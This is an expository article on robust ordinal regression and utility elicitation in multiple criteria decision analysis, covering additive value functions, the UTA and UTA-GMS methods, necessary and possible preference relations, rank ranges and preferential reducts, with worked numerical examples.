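# Robust ordinal regression and utility elicitation with sets of compatible value functions

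## Value functions and what stated preferences leave open

Robust ordinal regression is a family of methods for ranking or choosing among options that differ in several respects. It belongs to multiple criteria decision analysis, a branch of operational research that uses mathematical models of a person's preferences to recommend a decision. The person compares a few options that they know well, and the analyst works with every scoring rule that agrees with those comparisons. Older methods pick only one such rule. "Utility elicitation" is the broader name for asking people questions to learn how they score things.

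People need scoring rules because the things they care about conflict. Safer cars cost more, and houses near the centre are small. In *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis*, Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius (2025) describe combining conflicting criteria into one model as the main challenge of the field.

### Scores, values and weights

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, follows a buyer who has five houses to choose from (the options) and who cares about cost, closeness to the city centre, character and size (the criteria). A value function gives each house a single number, higher for better. In an additive value function that number is a sum with one term for each criterion:

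U(a) = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₙ(aₙ)

Here aᵢ is the performance of option a on criterion i, and the marginal value function uᵢ converts that performance into value. uᵢ never decreases as performance improves, but it need not be linear. Morton's buyer gains 50 points of value when the price drops from £220,000 to £180,000, but only about 30 when it drops from £160,000 to £120,000.

Analysts often write the same function with explicit weights, as U(a) = w₁v₁(a₁) + … + wₙvₙ(aₙ). Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level on the scale to 1 at the best, and the weights are non-negative and add to 1. A weight therefore measures the value of moving from worst to best on one criterion, relative to the same move on the others. The weight on cost depends on the range of costs being compared, so it should be large if the houses differ by £100,000 and tiny if they differ by £500.

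A smaller example has four options, P, Q, R and S, each scored out of ten on three criteria. The scores serve as the marginal values, so only the weights are unknown. For instance, the value of P is 9w₁ + 2w₂ + 5w₃.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| S | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Adding the terms assumes that the person can judge each criterion without looking at the others. If two options have the same levels on some criteria, changing the levels they share must not change the preference between them. Greco (2018), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Ordinal Regression and Robust Ordinal Regression*, gives the counterexample of someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. The first preference requires u(red) > u(white) and the second requires the reverse, so no sum of a dish value and a wine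 value can represent both.

The additive model also often fails in less clear-cut ways. Corrente, Greco and colleagues, in *Robust Ordinal Regression*, point out that fast cars usually accelerate well too, so for a buyer who likes sports cars, the two qualities together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, one practical warning sign is that a person declines to state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. Sometimes the analyst can repair the model by merging criteria. If Morton's buyer cares about a nearby swimming pool only when there is no park, for example, the analyst might merge the two into "somewhere to exercise". In other cases, addition is the wrong operation. Health economists multiply years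 of life by quality of life, since perfect health for no time is worth nothing. Still, the additive form remains the most widely used and studied preference model, according to Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*.

### What dominance settles

Some options can be compared without weights. One option dominates another when it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, and then every additive value function ranks it at least as high. Dominance decides one of the ten pairs among Morton's five houses. House 2 equals House 5 on cost, location and size, and has character, which House 5 lacks. Dominance decides none of the six pairs among P, Q, R and S.

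Usually, neither of two options dominates the other. If their scores on n criteria were independent random draws, one would dominate with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter for three criteria and about 3 per cent for six. Real criteria tend to conflict, which lowers the probability further. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual of 2009, states that "in practice, dominance is rare", and Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, call the ranking that dominance yields "usually very poor".

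### Asking for weights, or working back to them

To get further, the analyst can ask the person for the weights directly. Morton considers the natural question, "how important is cost compared with size?", meaningless because it doesn't specify how much cost or how much size. According to the Government Analysis Function, people asked this way typically give safety a high weight because safety matters, even when the options barely differ in safety.

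Careful practitioners ask about swings instead. In Morton's example, a fairy godmother offers to improve the worst imaginable house in one respect at a time. The buyer says which improvement to make first, then how much each of the others is worth relative to it. The answers are 1 for cost, 0.85 for closeness, 0.5 for size and 0.3 for character. After they are rescaled to add to 1, House 2 ranks first.

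People can answer such questions, but not very consistently. The Government Analysis Function warns that direct ratings of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another have limited repeatability, while rank orders repeat well. This favours an indirect route, in which the person says which of two whole options is better and the analyst infers the weights. Greco adds that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them, which he says psychologists have confirmed, though he names no experiment. However, a statement like "Q is better than S", though easy to make, contains far less information than "criterion 1 has weight 0.5".

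In the example, if Q is better than S, then 5w₁ + 7w₂ + 5w₃ must exceed 6w₁ + 5w₂ + 4w₃, which simplifies to 2w₂ + w₃ > w₁. The three weights are non-negative and add to 1, so only two can vary freely, and every weighting is a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle puts all the weight on one criterion.

```
                   all weight on criterion 1
                              *
                             / \
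                            /   \
                           /     \
                          /       \
                         /   P     \
                        /           \
                       /   Q         \
                      /               \
                     /                 \
                    *-------------------*
     all weight on criterion 2     all weight on criterion 3
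```

Each of the two letters marks a weighting and shows which option has the highest value there. At the upper point, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the values are 6.1 for P, 5.6 for Q, 5.3 for S and 4.8 for R. At the lower point, with weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), they are 6.0 for Q, 5.2 for R, 5.1 for S and 4.7 for P. Shifting 0.2 of the weight from the first criterion to the second moves P from first place to last.

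The statement that Q is better than S rules out the top corner of this triangle, which is one sixth of its area. The corner lies above a straight line from a third of the way down the left edge to halfway down the right edge. Both marked points remain, so if someone has said only that Q is better than S, the analyst can't rule out P as their first choice or their last.

Each further statement makes another straight cut, and the remaining region always has flat sides and sharp corners. With more than three weights, the region has more dimensions. A region of this kind, in any number of dimensions, is called a polytope. It can be explored with a linear programme, which is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknown numbers when other weighted sums of them must be at least, at most or equal to a fixed number. If a polytope is not empty, a solution always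 sits at one of its corners, and computers find it quickly. In the triangle, a linear programme can find the largest weight criterion 1 could carry if ties between Q and S are allowed. The answer is two thirds, at the corner (2/3, 1/3, 0).

### The UTA method

In *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982) built the UTA method (from the French *utilités additives*) on this idea. The person ranks a handful of reference options, which may be past choices, some of the present options, or invented ones that are easy to judge.

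UTA infers the marginal value functions as well as the weights. The analyst divides the scale of each criterion into a few equal intervals and treats the values at the breakpoints as unknowns, joined by straight lines. The total value of an option is then a weighted sum of the unknown steps from each breakpoint to the next, so a linear programme can solve for them. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) still starts from this form.

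Marginal value functions that bend can represent some rankings that straight lines cannot. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (Sobrie, Gillis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with four options scored out of 100 on two criteria. The person ranks (100, 0) and (0, 100) equal first, (25, 75) next and (75, 25) last. With straight-line marginal values, the tie forces equal weights, so all four options get a value of 0.5. If each line bends at 75, with a value there of 0.1 on the first criterion and 0.4 on the second, (25, 75) gets 0.43 and (75, 25) gets 0.23, which matches the person's order.

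Each reference option a also has an error term σ(a), an amount of value that the programme may add to make the ranking come out right. The programme minimises the sum of these errors under the following constraints:

- U(a) + σ(a) ≥ U(b) + σ(b) + δ, where the person ranks a above b
- U(a) + σ(a) = U(b) + σ(b), where the person ranks them equal
- no step between breakpoints is negative, the worst level on each criterion has value 0, and the best levels together have value 1

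The small positive number δ is needed because a linear programme cannot express "strictly greater". Siskos (2018) reports in *UTA Methods & Applications Part I* that a single error per option proved too crude, and that a 1985 revision gave each option two, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. If the smallest possible sum of errors is zero, some additive function reproduces the ranking exactly. If it is larger, the analyst can add breakpoints, ask the person to reconsider, or accept an approximate fit.

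### Many functions for one ranking

Value functions that fit a ranking perfectly can still weight the criteria very differently. In an example from Siskos, a traveller ranks five ways of making a trip by price, time and comfort: the suburban train first, two metro routes tied for second, then the bus, then a taxi. UTA can fit this ranking with no error using a weight on price anywhere from 0.05 to 0.94.

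The two fitted functions at those extremes are both consistent with every preference the traveller has stated, but they rank two new trips in opposite orders. One trip costs 2 and lasts 40 minutes, the other costs 30 and lasts 10 minutes, and neither offers any chance of a seat. The price-heavy function values the first trip at 0.94 and the second at 0.04. The other function, which puts nearly all the weight on time, values them at 0.05 and 0.95.

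A function that satisfies a list of strict comparisons usually does so with some room to spare, so slightly different functions satisfy them too. If one function fits, then in general infinitely many do, as Greco remarks, and they generally produce different rankings. Exact indifferences narrow the set of functions faster because they give equations, but they require the person to produce numbers again. For example, Auriau and colleagues ask what price would make a car with a 400-kilometre range exactly as attractive as a €30,000 car with a 200-kilometre range, and their two imaginary drivers answer €34,000 and €43,000.

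Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, measured how much stated preferences leave open, using 353 Belgian road projects scored on six criteria. In place of a decision-maker, they used a known formula with fixed weights to compare 25 reference projects, which they had designed to be as informative as possible. UTA reproduced these comparisons without error, but the weight on socio-economic effects, which was 0.20 in the formula, could still lie anywhere between 0.09 and 0.28.

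They then tried three rules for picking one function. The first averages the extreme solutions, as Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos had proposed. The second maximizes the smallest gap in value between reference projects. The third maximizes that gap and the smallest step between breakpoints together. All three fit the 25 reference projects perfectly. On the 353 real projects, their rank correlations with the true order (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) were 0.911, 0.872 and 0.965, so roughly 4, 6 and 2 pairs in a hundred were in the wrong order. The averaged function also missed three of the true top 25. These errors occurred even though the questions were well chosen and none of the answers were mistaken.

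The third rule's success does not make it the right one. It favours even steps, and therefore nearly straight marginal values, and the formula's marginal values were straight. When Beuthe and Scannella substituted a curved formula, the third rule's lead over the average shrank to 0.930 against 0.899. In that second test, the widest-gap rule left only narrow ranges for the weights, and none of the six ranges contained the true weight.

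Any rule for choosing one value function from those that fit a person's stated preferences adds something the person never said. Greco and colleagues write that older methods either choose the function arbitrarily or leave the choice to the person, who must then compare the shapes of marginal value curves, which most people find hard. Their own method keeps all the functions that fit.

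## From stated preferences to a compatible set

UTA-GMS, a 2008 method by Greco and colleagues, can work from a few comparisons between reference options, whereas UTA needs a complete ranking of them. Its marginal value functions can be any non-decreasing functions. The compatible set consists of all additive value functions that agree with the comparisons.

### Turning a comparison into constraints

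Suppose a person has made only one statement, that P = (9, 2, 5) is better than Q = (5, 7, 5). The unknowns are the values of the scores involved, such as u₁(9) and u₁(5), and the value of a perfect 10 on each criterion. The constraints are those of UTA without the error terms, where ε is the small positive margin:

- U(P) ≥ U(Q) + ε, or U(P) = U(Q) if the person had called the two equally good
- 0 ≤ u₁(5) ≤ u₁(9) ≤ u₁(10), and likewise on the other two criteria
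- u₁(0) = u₂(0) = u₃(0) = 0 and u₁(10) + u₂(10) + u₃(10) = 1, so that every option has a total value between 0 and 1

The last constraint keeps one version of each function without excluding any preferences. Doubling every value, or adding the same amount to every value on one criterion, does not change any comparison between options.

The analyst doesn't have to choose any breakpoints. The comparison of P with Q depends on u₁ only at 5 and 9, and a non-decreasing curve can join any non-decreasing values at those two scores. To compare further options such as R and S, the analyst adds the values at their scores as unknowns. This short list of unknowns covers all non-decreasing curves exactly, so extra points would add no new functions. Extra breakpoints do enlarge the set of functions in UTA, and Greco and colleagues object that choosing their number is arbitrary and restrictive.

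In the example of P, Q, R and S, only the weights are unknown, so the statement means that 9w₁ + 2w₂ + 5w₃ > 5w₁ + 7w₂ + 5w₃, which simplifies to 4w₁ > 5w₂. With ties allowed, this becomes 4w₁ ≥ 5w₂. The remaining weightings form a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (5/9, 4/9, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which has four ninths of the original area. It still includes the weighting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), under which P comes first, but no longer includes (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), under which P comes last.

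The size of the margin can matter. On this ten-point scale, a margin of 1 would require 4w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1, which caps the weight on criterion 3 at three quarters, even though P and Q score the same on that criterion and the person has said nothing about it. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Słowiński, 2007) avoids this by treating the margin, ε, as another unknown. The analyst finds the largest ε that the constraints allow, and if it is positive, at least one compatible function exists. Here the largest ε is 4, at the corner (1, 0, 0), but only its sign matters. If no positive ε exists, the compatible set is empty, and some statement or assumption must be dropped.

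### Other kinds of statement

People can say more than that one option beats another. Each of the following statements also translates into constraints on U:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "I prefer P to Q more strongly than I prefer Q to S" | U(P) − U(Q) ≥ U(Q) − U(S) + ε |
| "P is acceptable and Q is not" | U(P) ≥ t and U(Q) ≤ t − ε, where the threshold t is unknown |
| "P belongs in the top two" | U(P) + M·vₓ ≥ U(x) for x = Q, R and S, where each vₓ is 0 or 1 and at most one of them is 1 |
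| "I would take Q for certain over an even chance of P or R" | U(Q) ≥ ½U(P) + ½U(R) + ε |

The first row comes from GRIP (Generalized Regression with Intensities of Preference), a method by Figueira and his co-authors. In the example, this row gives 5w₁ > 7w₂ + w₃, which would reduce the remaining area from 44 to 35 per cent of the original triangle. GRIP also accepts comparisons between changes on a single criterion. Morton's house buyer could say that a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth more than one from £160,000 to £120,000, which constrains the shape of the marginal value function for price. Some older methods require a judgement on every pair, but GRIP lets people give only the judgements they feel sure of. This is useful if judgements of intensity aren't very repeatable, as the Government Analysis Function warns.

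The second row covers sorting problems, in which the analyst compares each option with a standard instead of with the other options, as when a bank grades borrowers from AAA down to B−. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, describes the UTADIS method, which combines an additive value function with thresholds between the classes. Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019), in *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting*, mention a second approach, which defines each class by example options instead of thresholds. An option from a better class must then have a higher value than one from a worse class. In either approach, putting two options in the same class does not determine which has the higher value.

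In the third row, M is large enough that the inequality always holds when vₓ = 1. At most one option may therefore beat P. Greco and colleagues use the same kind of switch to find the smallest group of statements to drop when the statements conflict. Requiring a rank makes the calculation harder because the compatible set may no longer be a polytope. For example, the weightings (0.52, 0.48, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both satisfy the requirement, since only Q beats P at the first and only R does at the second, but the point halfway between them violates it because Q and R both beat P there.

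The gamble in the last row gives 3.5w₂ > w₁ + 2w₃ if the person ranks gambles by their average utility. U must then be a utility function, which reflects attitudes to risk as well as the ranking of riskless options. Squaring a non-negative value function leaves the ranking of riskless options unchanged but makes gambles more attractive. A value function that fits every comparison of riskless options may therefore rank gambles wrongly.

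### When the person's values lie outside the family

All of these constraints assume that the person's value function belongs to the family the analyst has chosen. For example, a person might place no value on criterion 1 up to a score of 5, after which its value rises steadily to 0.45 at a score of 10. The value of criterion 2 rises steadily to 0.55 at a score of 5 and then stays there, and criterion 3 doesn't matter to them. This person values S at 0.64, P at 0.58, and Q and R at 0.55.

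This person truthfully says that P is better than Q. The analyst assumes a weighted sum of the scores and finds many weightings that fit this answer. All of them rank P above S, because 3w₁ − 3w₂ + w₃ is positive whenever 4w₁ > 5w₂, but the person prefers S. The analyst cannot tell from the calculation that every compatible function is wrong about this pair. Asking the person to compare P and S would have revealed the error, since no weighting fits both answers.

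The analyst also cannot easily verify in advance that the person's values belong to the assumed family. Wakker (1988) points out that for finite structures the exact conditions for an additive representation form an infinite sequence of axioms, which nobody can test in a straightforward way. A linear programme can check whether a particular list of preference statements fits the family, but a short list will often fit even when the person's values do not belong to it.

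The obvious remedy is a wider family of marginal value functions. Liu and colleagues describe four families. The linear family has one unknown per criterion, its weight. The piecewise-linear family has one for each interval between breakpoints, and with enough intervals it can approximate any curve. Splines replace the straight pieces with cubic ones that join smoothly, because a sudden change of slope at a breakpoint can be hard to interpret. The general monotone family, which UTA-GMS uses, contains the other three and assumes only that a higher score is never worse. A piecewise-linear family with a single breakpoint at 5 on each criterion is wide enough to represent the person who prefers S, which removes the false conclusion about P and S.

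However, true conclusions disappear too. In the general monotone family, "P is better than Q" means only that the step from 5 to 9 on criterion 1 is worth more than the step from 2 to 7 on criterion 2. This settles another pair that dominance leaves open only if the better option's advantage on criterion 1 covers the whole range from 5 to 9, and it is worse only on criterion 2, within the range from 2 to 7. So (10, 3, 5) must beat (4, 6, 5), but P need not beat S, because the step from 6 to 9 covers only part of the range from 5 to 9. The statement settles none of the other five pairs among P, Q, R and S.

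Spliet and Tervonen (2014) studied such inferences in *Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements* and concluded that general additive models are unlikely to be useful by themselves when people only compare whole options. GRIP's comparisons of steps on one criterion can help, since they rule out some of the more extreme curves. Without them, the analyst has to assume something about the curves' shapes.

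### Interacting criteria

Adding up the values of separate criteria doesn't work when the criteria interact, however flexible the value curves are. The sports-car buyer, for example, values speed and acceleration together at less than the sum of their separate values. The Choquet integral, the most studied model of such interactions, gives a weight μ to every group of criteria as well as to each single one. The weight of the full set of criteria is 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight. For this buyer, μ(speed, acceleration) is less than μ(speed) + μ(acceleration).

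To value an option, the analyst works upwards through its scores, multiplies each rise by the weight of the group of criteria that reach the new level, and adds the results. All three of P's scores reach 2, criteria 1 and 3 reach 5, and criterion 1 alone reaches 9. P's value is therefore 2 + 3μ(1,3) + 4μ(1), and Q's is 5 + 2μ(2). "P is better than Q" becomes 3μ(1,3) + 4μ(1) > 3 + 2μ(2), which is still linear in the unknowns. If the weight of every group equals the sum of its members' weights, the inequality reduces to 4w₁ > 5w₂.

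This family also leaves the order of P and S open. Suppose that criterion 1 has weight 0.45 alone, criterion 2 has none alone, the two together have weight 1, and criterion 3 adds nothing to any group. Then P is worth 5.15, Q 5 and S 5.45. S gains because it is reasonably good on both criteria 1 and 2, which reinforce each other.

Three criteria require six unknown weights, and ten require 1,022. The calculation also compares scores across criteria, so the scores must share a common scale, but it is not obvious what fuel consumption is as good as a top speed of 200 kilometres per hour. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that adds bonuses and penalties for particular combinations to an additive value function and needs no common scale.

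### Trusting the simplest models that fit

If a family of value functions can represent every possible order of the options, the stated preferences imply nothing new except by chaining, such as A over C from A over B and B over C. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, start from such a family but draw conclusions only from the simplest functions that fit the preferences. Their options are sets of features, such as combinations of frozen yogurt flavours. The utility of a combination is the sum of the numbers attached to the flavours and groups of flavours in it. In one of their examples, four elements are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first three together carry a penalty of 10. This model needs five numbers, whereas one with a number for every group of up to three elements needs 14.

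The method uses the person's statements to choose which groups have numbers. Among the selections that fit the statements, it first keeps those whose largest group is as small as possible, then those with the fewest groups, and finally those with the smallest total size. Several selections can tie, so the method predicts that A beats B only if every compatible function under every tied selection ranks A above B.

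The tied selections can contradict each other. If someone prefers chocolate yogurt to coffee yogurt, one selection gives chocolate a positive number and ignores coffee, while another, equally simple, gives coffee a negative number and ignores chocolate. The first implies that yogurt with both flavors is better than plain yogurt, and the second implies that it is worse. The method therefore doesn't predict which of those two the person would prefer.

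Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from 50 people, using eight genres as the features. They measured precision, the share of predictions that were right, and counted any prediction about two films with equal ratings as wrong. The method made a prediction for 60 per cent of film pairs, with a precision of 0.76. Linear regression and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, made a prediction for every pair, with a precision of 0.55. On pairs with different ratings, the two standard methods were right about nine times in ten. The cautious method's advantage in precision therefore comes mostly from making fewer predictions about ties.

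Choosing a simple model also assumes that the person's preferences are simple. Suppose the person with the penalty of 10 has compared only single flavours and pairs. An additive model fits all their answers, so the method leaves out terms for larger groups. It then predicts that adding the first flavour to the second and third improves the combination, when it actually ruins it. The method can detect the clash only if someone asks about all three flavours together.

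Zhou and colleagues apply the preference for simplicity to the criteria themselves, on the grounds that people who face many criteria may attend to only a few. Each criterion gets a switch that is 0 or 1, and the programme minimises

p·φ + (number of criteria in use)

where φ limits how much the value gained can change from one interval of a marginal value function to the next. It is 0 when all the functions are straight, and p determines how much straightness counts. Adding a penalty for complexity in this way is known as regularisation. When the statements are inconsistent, the programme also penalises errors of fit.

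In their invented example, a car maker has ten possible suppliers and ten criteria, and an expert makes eight comparisons. When p is 10 or less, two criteria are enough, green image and pollution, but their marginal value functions are bent. When p is between 20 and 180, the programme adds green product innovation and the functions become nearly straight. When p is 200 or more, it uses four criteria and all the functions are straight.

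Zhou and colleagues also list the sets of criteria that can reproduce all eight comparisons with no unnecessary criterion. With five intervals per criterion, there are 17 such sets. Each criterion belongs to at least three of them, but none belongs to all 17. Pollution belongs to 13, which they take as a sign that the expert probably relied on it. This is weak evidence, because a criterion can also appear often just by happening to separate these ten suppliers in the right direction.

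The choice of p even affects which supplier ranks first. Supplier 2 ranks first in the models with two and three criteria but third in the model with four, where supplier 5 ranks first. None of the expert's eight comparisons involves supplier 2.

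## Necessary and possible preference

Compatible value functions usually agree about some pairs of options and disagree about others. Greco and colleagues separate these cases with two relations:

- a is necessarily at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every function U in the compatible set
- a is possibly at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one function U in the compatible set

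One alternative is necessarily preferred to another if every compatible value function gives it a value at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one compatible function does. Both definitions assume that a compatible function exists. Otherwise, necessary preference would hold for every pair of alternatives and possible preference for none.

### Two optimisations for each pair

The compatible set usually contains infinitely many functions, but the analyst only has to find the two extremes:

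- d(a, b) = the minimum of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set
- D(a, b) = the maximum of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set

The necessary preference for a over b holds exactly when d(a, b) ≥ 0, because every compatible value function then gives a at least the value of b. The possible preference holds exactly when D(a, b) ≥ 0. If the constraints are linear, d(a, b) and D(a, b) can each be found with a linear programme. Since D(b, a) = −d(a, b), the minima alone determine both relations. This takes one programme per ordered pair, so four options require 12 programmes and 24 options require 552. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) still uses these definitions and solves linear programmes for each pair.

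The example with P, Q, R and S is small enough to solve by hand. The weightings compatible with the statement "P is better than Q" fill a triangle, and the difference in value between any two options reaches its minimum and maximum at the triangle's corners.

| Difference | at (1, 0, 0) | at (5/9, 4/9, 0) | at (0, 0, 1) | Necessary preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P − Q | 4 | 0 | 0 | P over Q |
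| P − R | 6 | 2 | −4 | none |
| P − S | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | P over S |
| Q − R | 2 | 2 | −4 | none |
| Q − S | −1 | 1/3 | 1 | none |
| R − S | −3 | −5/3 | 5 | none |

The smallest difference between P and S is 1/3, so P beats S under every compatible weighting, although the person never mentioned S. This doesn't follow from dominance, because P scores lower than S on criterion 2. It doesn't follow from transitivity through Q either, because Q would have to beat S under every compatible weighting, and the table shows that this pair is open.

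The two zeros in the first row occur on the edge of the triangle where P and Q tie. The person said P is better than Q, so that edge is not part of the compatible set, and Q is not possibly as good as P. S is not possibly as good as P either. In each of the other four pairs, either option could be better.

### Properties of the two relations

The necessary relation is reflexive, because U(a) ≥ U(a) for every compatible value function U. It is transitive, because if U(a) ≥ U(b) and U(b) ≥ U(c) for every such U, then U(a) ≥ U(c) for every such U. It can be incomplete, as with P and R.

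The possible relation is complete, because any compatible function assigns numbers to a and b, and one of these is at least as large as the other. However, the relation need not be transitive, because two possible preferences can depend on different functions. For example, S is possibly at least as good as R, since S is worth 6 and R 3 when criterion 1 has all the weight. R is possibly at least as good as P, since the weights (0.1, 0, 0.9) give R 8.4 and P 5.4. But S is not possibly at least as good as P, since no compatible weighting makes S as good as P.

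For any pair of options a and b, either a is necessarily at least as good as b, or b is possibly at least as good as a. If the first doesn't hold, some compatible function has U(b) > U(a), so the second does. Both can hold if some compatible function gives a and b the same value.

If a is necessarily at least as good as b, and b is possibly at least as good as c, then a is possibly at least as good as c, because any compatible value function that rates b at least as high as c also rates a at least as high as b.

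Each new preference statement can only remove functions from the compatible set. Anything true of all the functions is still true of those that are left, so the necessary relation can only grow and the possible relation can only shrink, as long as at least one function remains. Before the person makes any statements, the necessary relation contains only the pairs in which one option scores at least as high as the other on every criterion.

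The first comparison not already settled by dominance adds at least one pair to the necessary relation, but later ones can be redundant, although Greco and colleagues write that every such comparison adds a pair. For example, after "P is better than Q", the statement "P is better than S" adds nothing. "R is better than P" would instead settle all four open pairs and leave only the order R, P, Q, S.

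Because the relations are nested, the analyst can also track how certain each conclusion is. In an example from Greco and colleagues, a chief executive is hiring a sales manager. He has interviewed four candidates and ranks them confidently, but is less sure about a fifth, Martin, whom he has not met. The method computes the necessary relation first without the statements about Martin and then with them. Conclusions that appear only in the second relation are less certain.

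### Which pairs of relations can arise

Giarlotta and Greco (2013), in *Necessary and possible preference structures*, studied such pairs of relations without assuming any criteria or value functions. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *Modal preference structures*, restate their four axioms:

1. The necessary relation is reflexive and transitive.
2. Every necessary preference is also a possible preference.
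3. A necessary preference followed by a possible one, or a possible one followed by a necessary one, gives a possible preference.
4. For any a and b, either a is necessarily at least as good as b, or b is possibly at least as good as a.

The short proofs above show that every non-empty compatible set satisfies these axioms. Giarlotta and Greco proved the converse. Whenever two relations satisfy the axioms, there is a set of complete rankings, with ties allowed, that produces both of them. The necessary relation contains the preferences that all the rankings share, and the possible relation contains those that appear in at least one. (Decision theorists call a set of functions that generates a relation by unanimity a multi-utility representation of it.)

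The traditional theory of rational choice requires a single preference relation to be both complete and transitive. Here the necessary relation is transitive, the possible relation is complete, and the third and fourth axioms connect the two. The second and fourth axioms together imply that the possible relation is complete.

The set of rankings in the theorem is not unique. Before the person has said anything about P, Q, R and S, either option could be better in each of the six pairs. The set of all 24 orders of the four options would produce the same two relations, but weighted sums cannot produce all 24 because they never put S first. A mixture of 30 per cent P and 70 per cent Q scores (6.2, 5.5, 5), which is better than S's (6, 5, 4) on every criterion, so at least one of P and Q beats S whatever the weights. S can beat either of them, but neither relation records that it can't beat both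 at once.

### The range of ranks

Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Extreme ranking analysis in robust ordinal regression*, recover some of the lost information by computing the best and worst rank that each option takes over the whole compatible set. To find the best rank of a, the programme gives each rival b a switch v_b that is 0 or 1, and minimises the sum of the switches under the constraints

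U(a) + M·v_b ≥ U(b) for every rival b

where M is a large number. A switch has to be 1 only if b beats a, so the minimum is the smallest number of rivals that can finish ahead of a. The best rank is one more than that. A similar programme finds the worst rank.

| Option | Ranks before any statement | Ranks after "P is better than Q" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| R | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
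| S | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

Kadziński and Tervonen (2013), in *Robust multi-criteria ranking with additive value models and holistic pair-wise preference statements*, proved that if the compatible functions never tie two options, an option takes every rank between its best and its worst.

A set of value functions that reproduces the pairwise relations can still give the wrong range of ranks. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) shows how to find the smallest number of value functions that reproduces the necessary relation and its open pairs. In the example, two are enough. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the order P, S, Q, R, and the weights (0.1, 0, 0.9) give R, P, Q, S. P beats Q and S in both orders, and every other pair is reversed. Q comes third in both, but the weights (0.6, 0, 0.4) put it last, behind P, R and S, so the two functions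 alone would give the wrong range of ranks for Q.

A larger example comes from Kadziński, Corrente and colleagues (2014), in *Preferential reducts and constructs in robust multiple criteria ranking and sorting*. They ranked 24 countries in Asia and Australasia on the five criteria of the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2010 democracy index. The marginal value functions were straight lines, and an imaginary decision-maker made five comparisons:

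1. Japan over South Korea
2. Fiji over Thailand
3. the Philippines over Mongolia
4. Indonesia over Malaysia
5. Kyrgyzstan over Kazakhstan

With no comparisons, the gap between a country's best and worst ranks averaged about eight places. The five comparisons reduced this gap to three. The range for the Philippines shrank from 5–23 to 5–8, and Kazakhstan could only be sixteenth. Singapore, which does well on some criteria and badly on others, still ranged from ninth to fifteenth.

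### Tracing a conclusion to its statements

None of the person's five comparisons mentions Papua New Guinea, so the person may reasonably ask why it must rank at least as high as Malaysia. Kadziński and colleagues explain such a conclusion with a preferential reduct, which is a set of the person's statements that forces the conclusion but would no longer do so if any statement were removed from the set.

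The search for a reduct relies on proof by contradiction. To test whether a is necessarily at least as good as b, the analyst adds the opposite claim, that b is better, to the constraints. If no function satisfies all of them, the preference is necessary. The test involves two questions, whether a preference follows from a list of statements and whether a list is consistent. *Preference inference based on Pareto models* (George and Wilson, 2016) treats these as the basic problems of reasoning about incomplete preferences.

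Once the analyst has a contradiction, they remove the statements one at a time, putting a statement back only if the contradiction disappears without it. After one pass through the list, the remaining statements form a reduct.

The result can depend on the order of removal. For Papua New Guinea over Malaysia, one reduct contains comparisons 2 and 3, and the only other contains 1, 3 and 5. An analyst who tries to remove comparison 1 first gets the shorter explanation, and one who starts with comparison 2 gets the longer one. Only comparison 3, the Philippines over Mongolia, is in both, so the conclusion would still hold without any other single comparison, but not without this one. Kadziński and colleagues call the statements common to all reducts the core.

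Finding one reduct takes at most one linear programme per statement, but finding all of them can take 2ᵏ programmes for k statements, which is 32 for five statements and more than a million for twenty. Kadziński and colleagues consider this manageable because people rarely make dozens of comparisons.

The same approach explains ranks. Taiwan could have ranked as low as twelfth without any comparisons, but comparison 3 alone keeps it in the top five. The analyst can also look for statements the person could withdraw to make an excluded preference possible. For example, Singapore can't rank as high as the Philippines, but it could if the person withdrew either comparison 3 or comparison 5. The largest sets of statements that would still allow the excluded preference are called preferential constructs.

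A reduct can correct a plausible but wrong explanation. Suppose the person had said that P is better than Q and that Q is better than S. With weighted sums, the first statement alone implies that P is better than S, and it is the only reduct. The person would probably think that the conclusion depends on both statements.

This explanation leaves out an assumption about the family of value functions. Kadziński and colleagues define a reduct relative to a particular family, and deliberately list only the person's statements in it, not the constraints that define the family. If the marginal value functions could be any non-decreasing curves, "P is better than Q" would not imply that P is better than S, and the reduct would contain both links of the chain.

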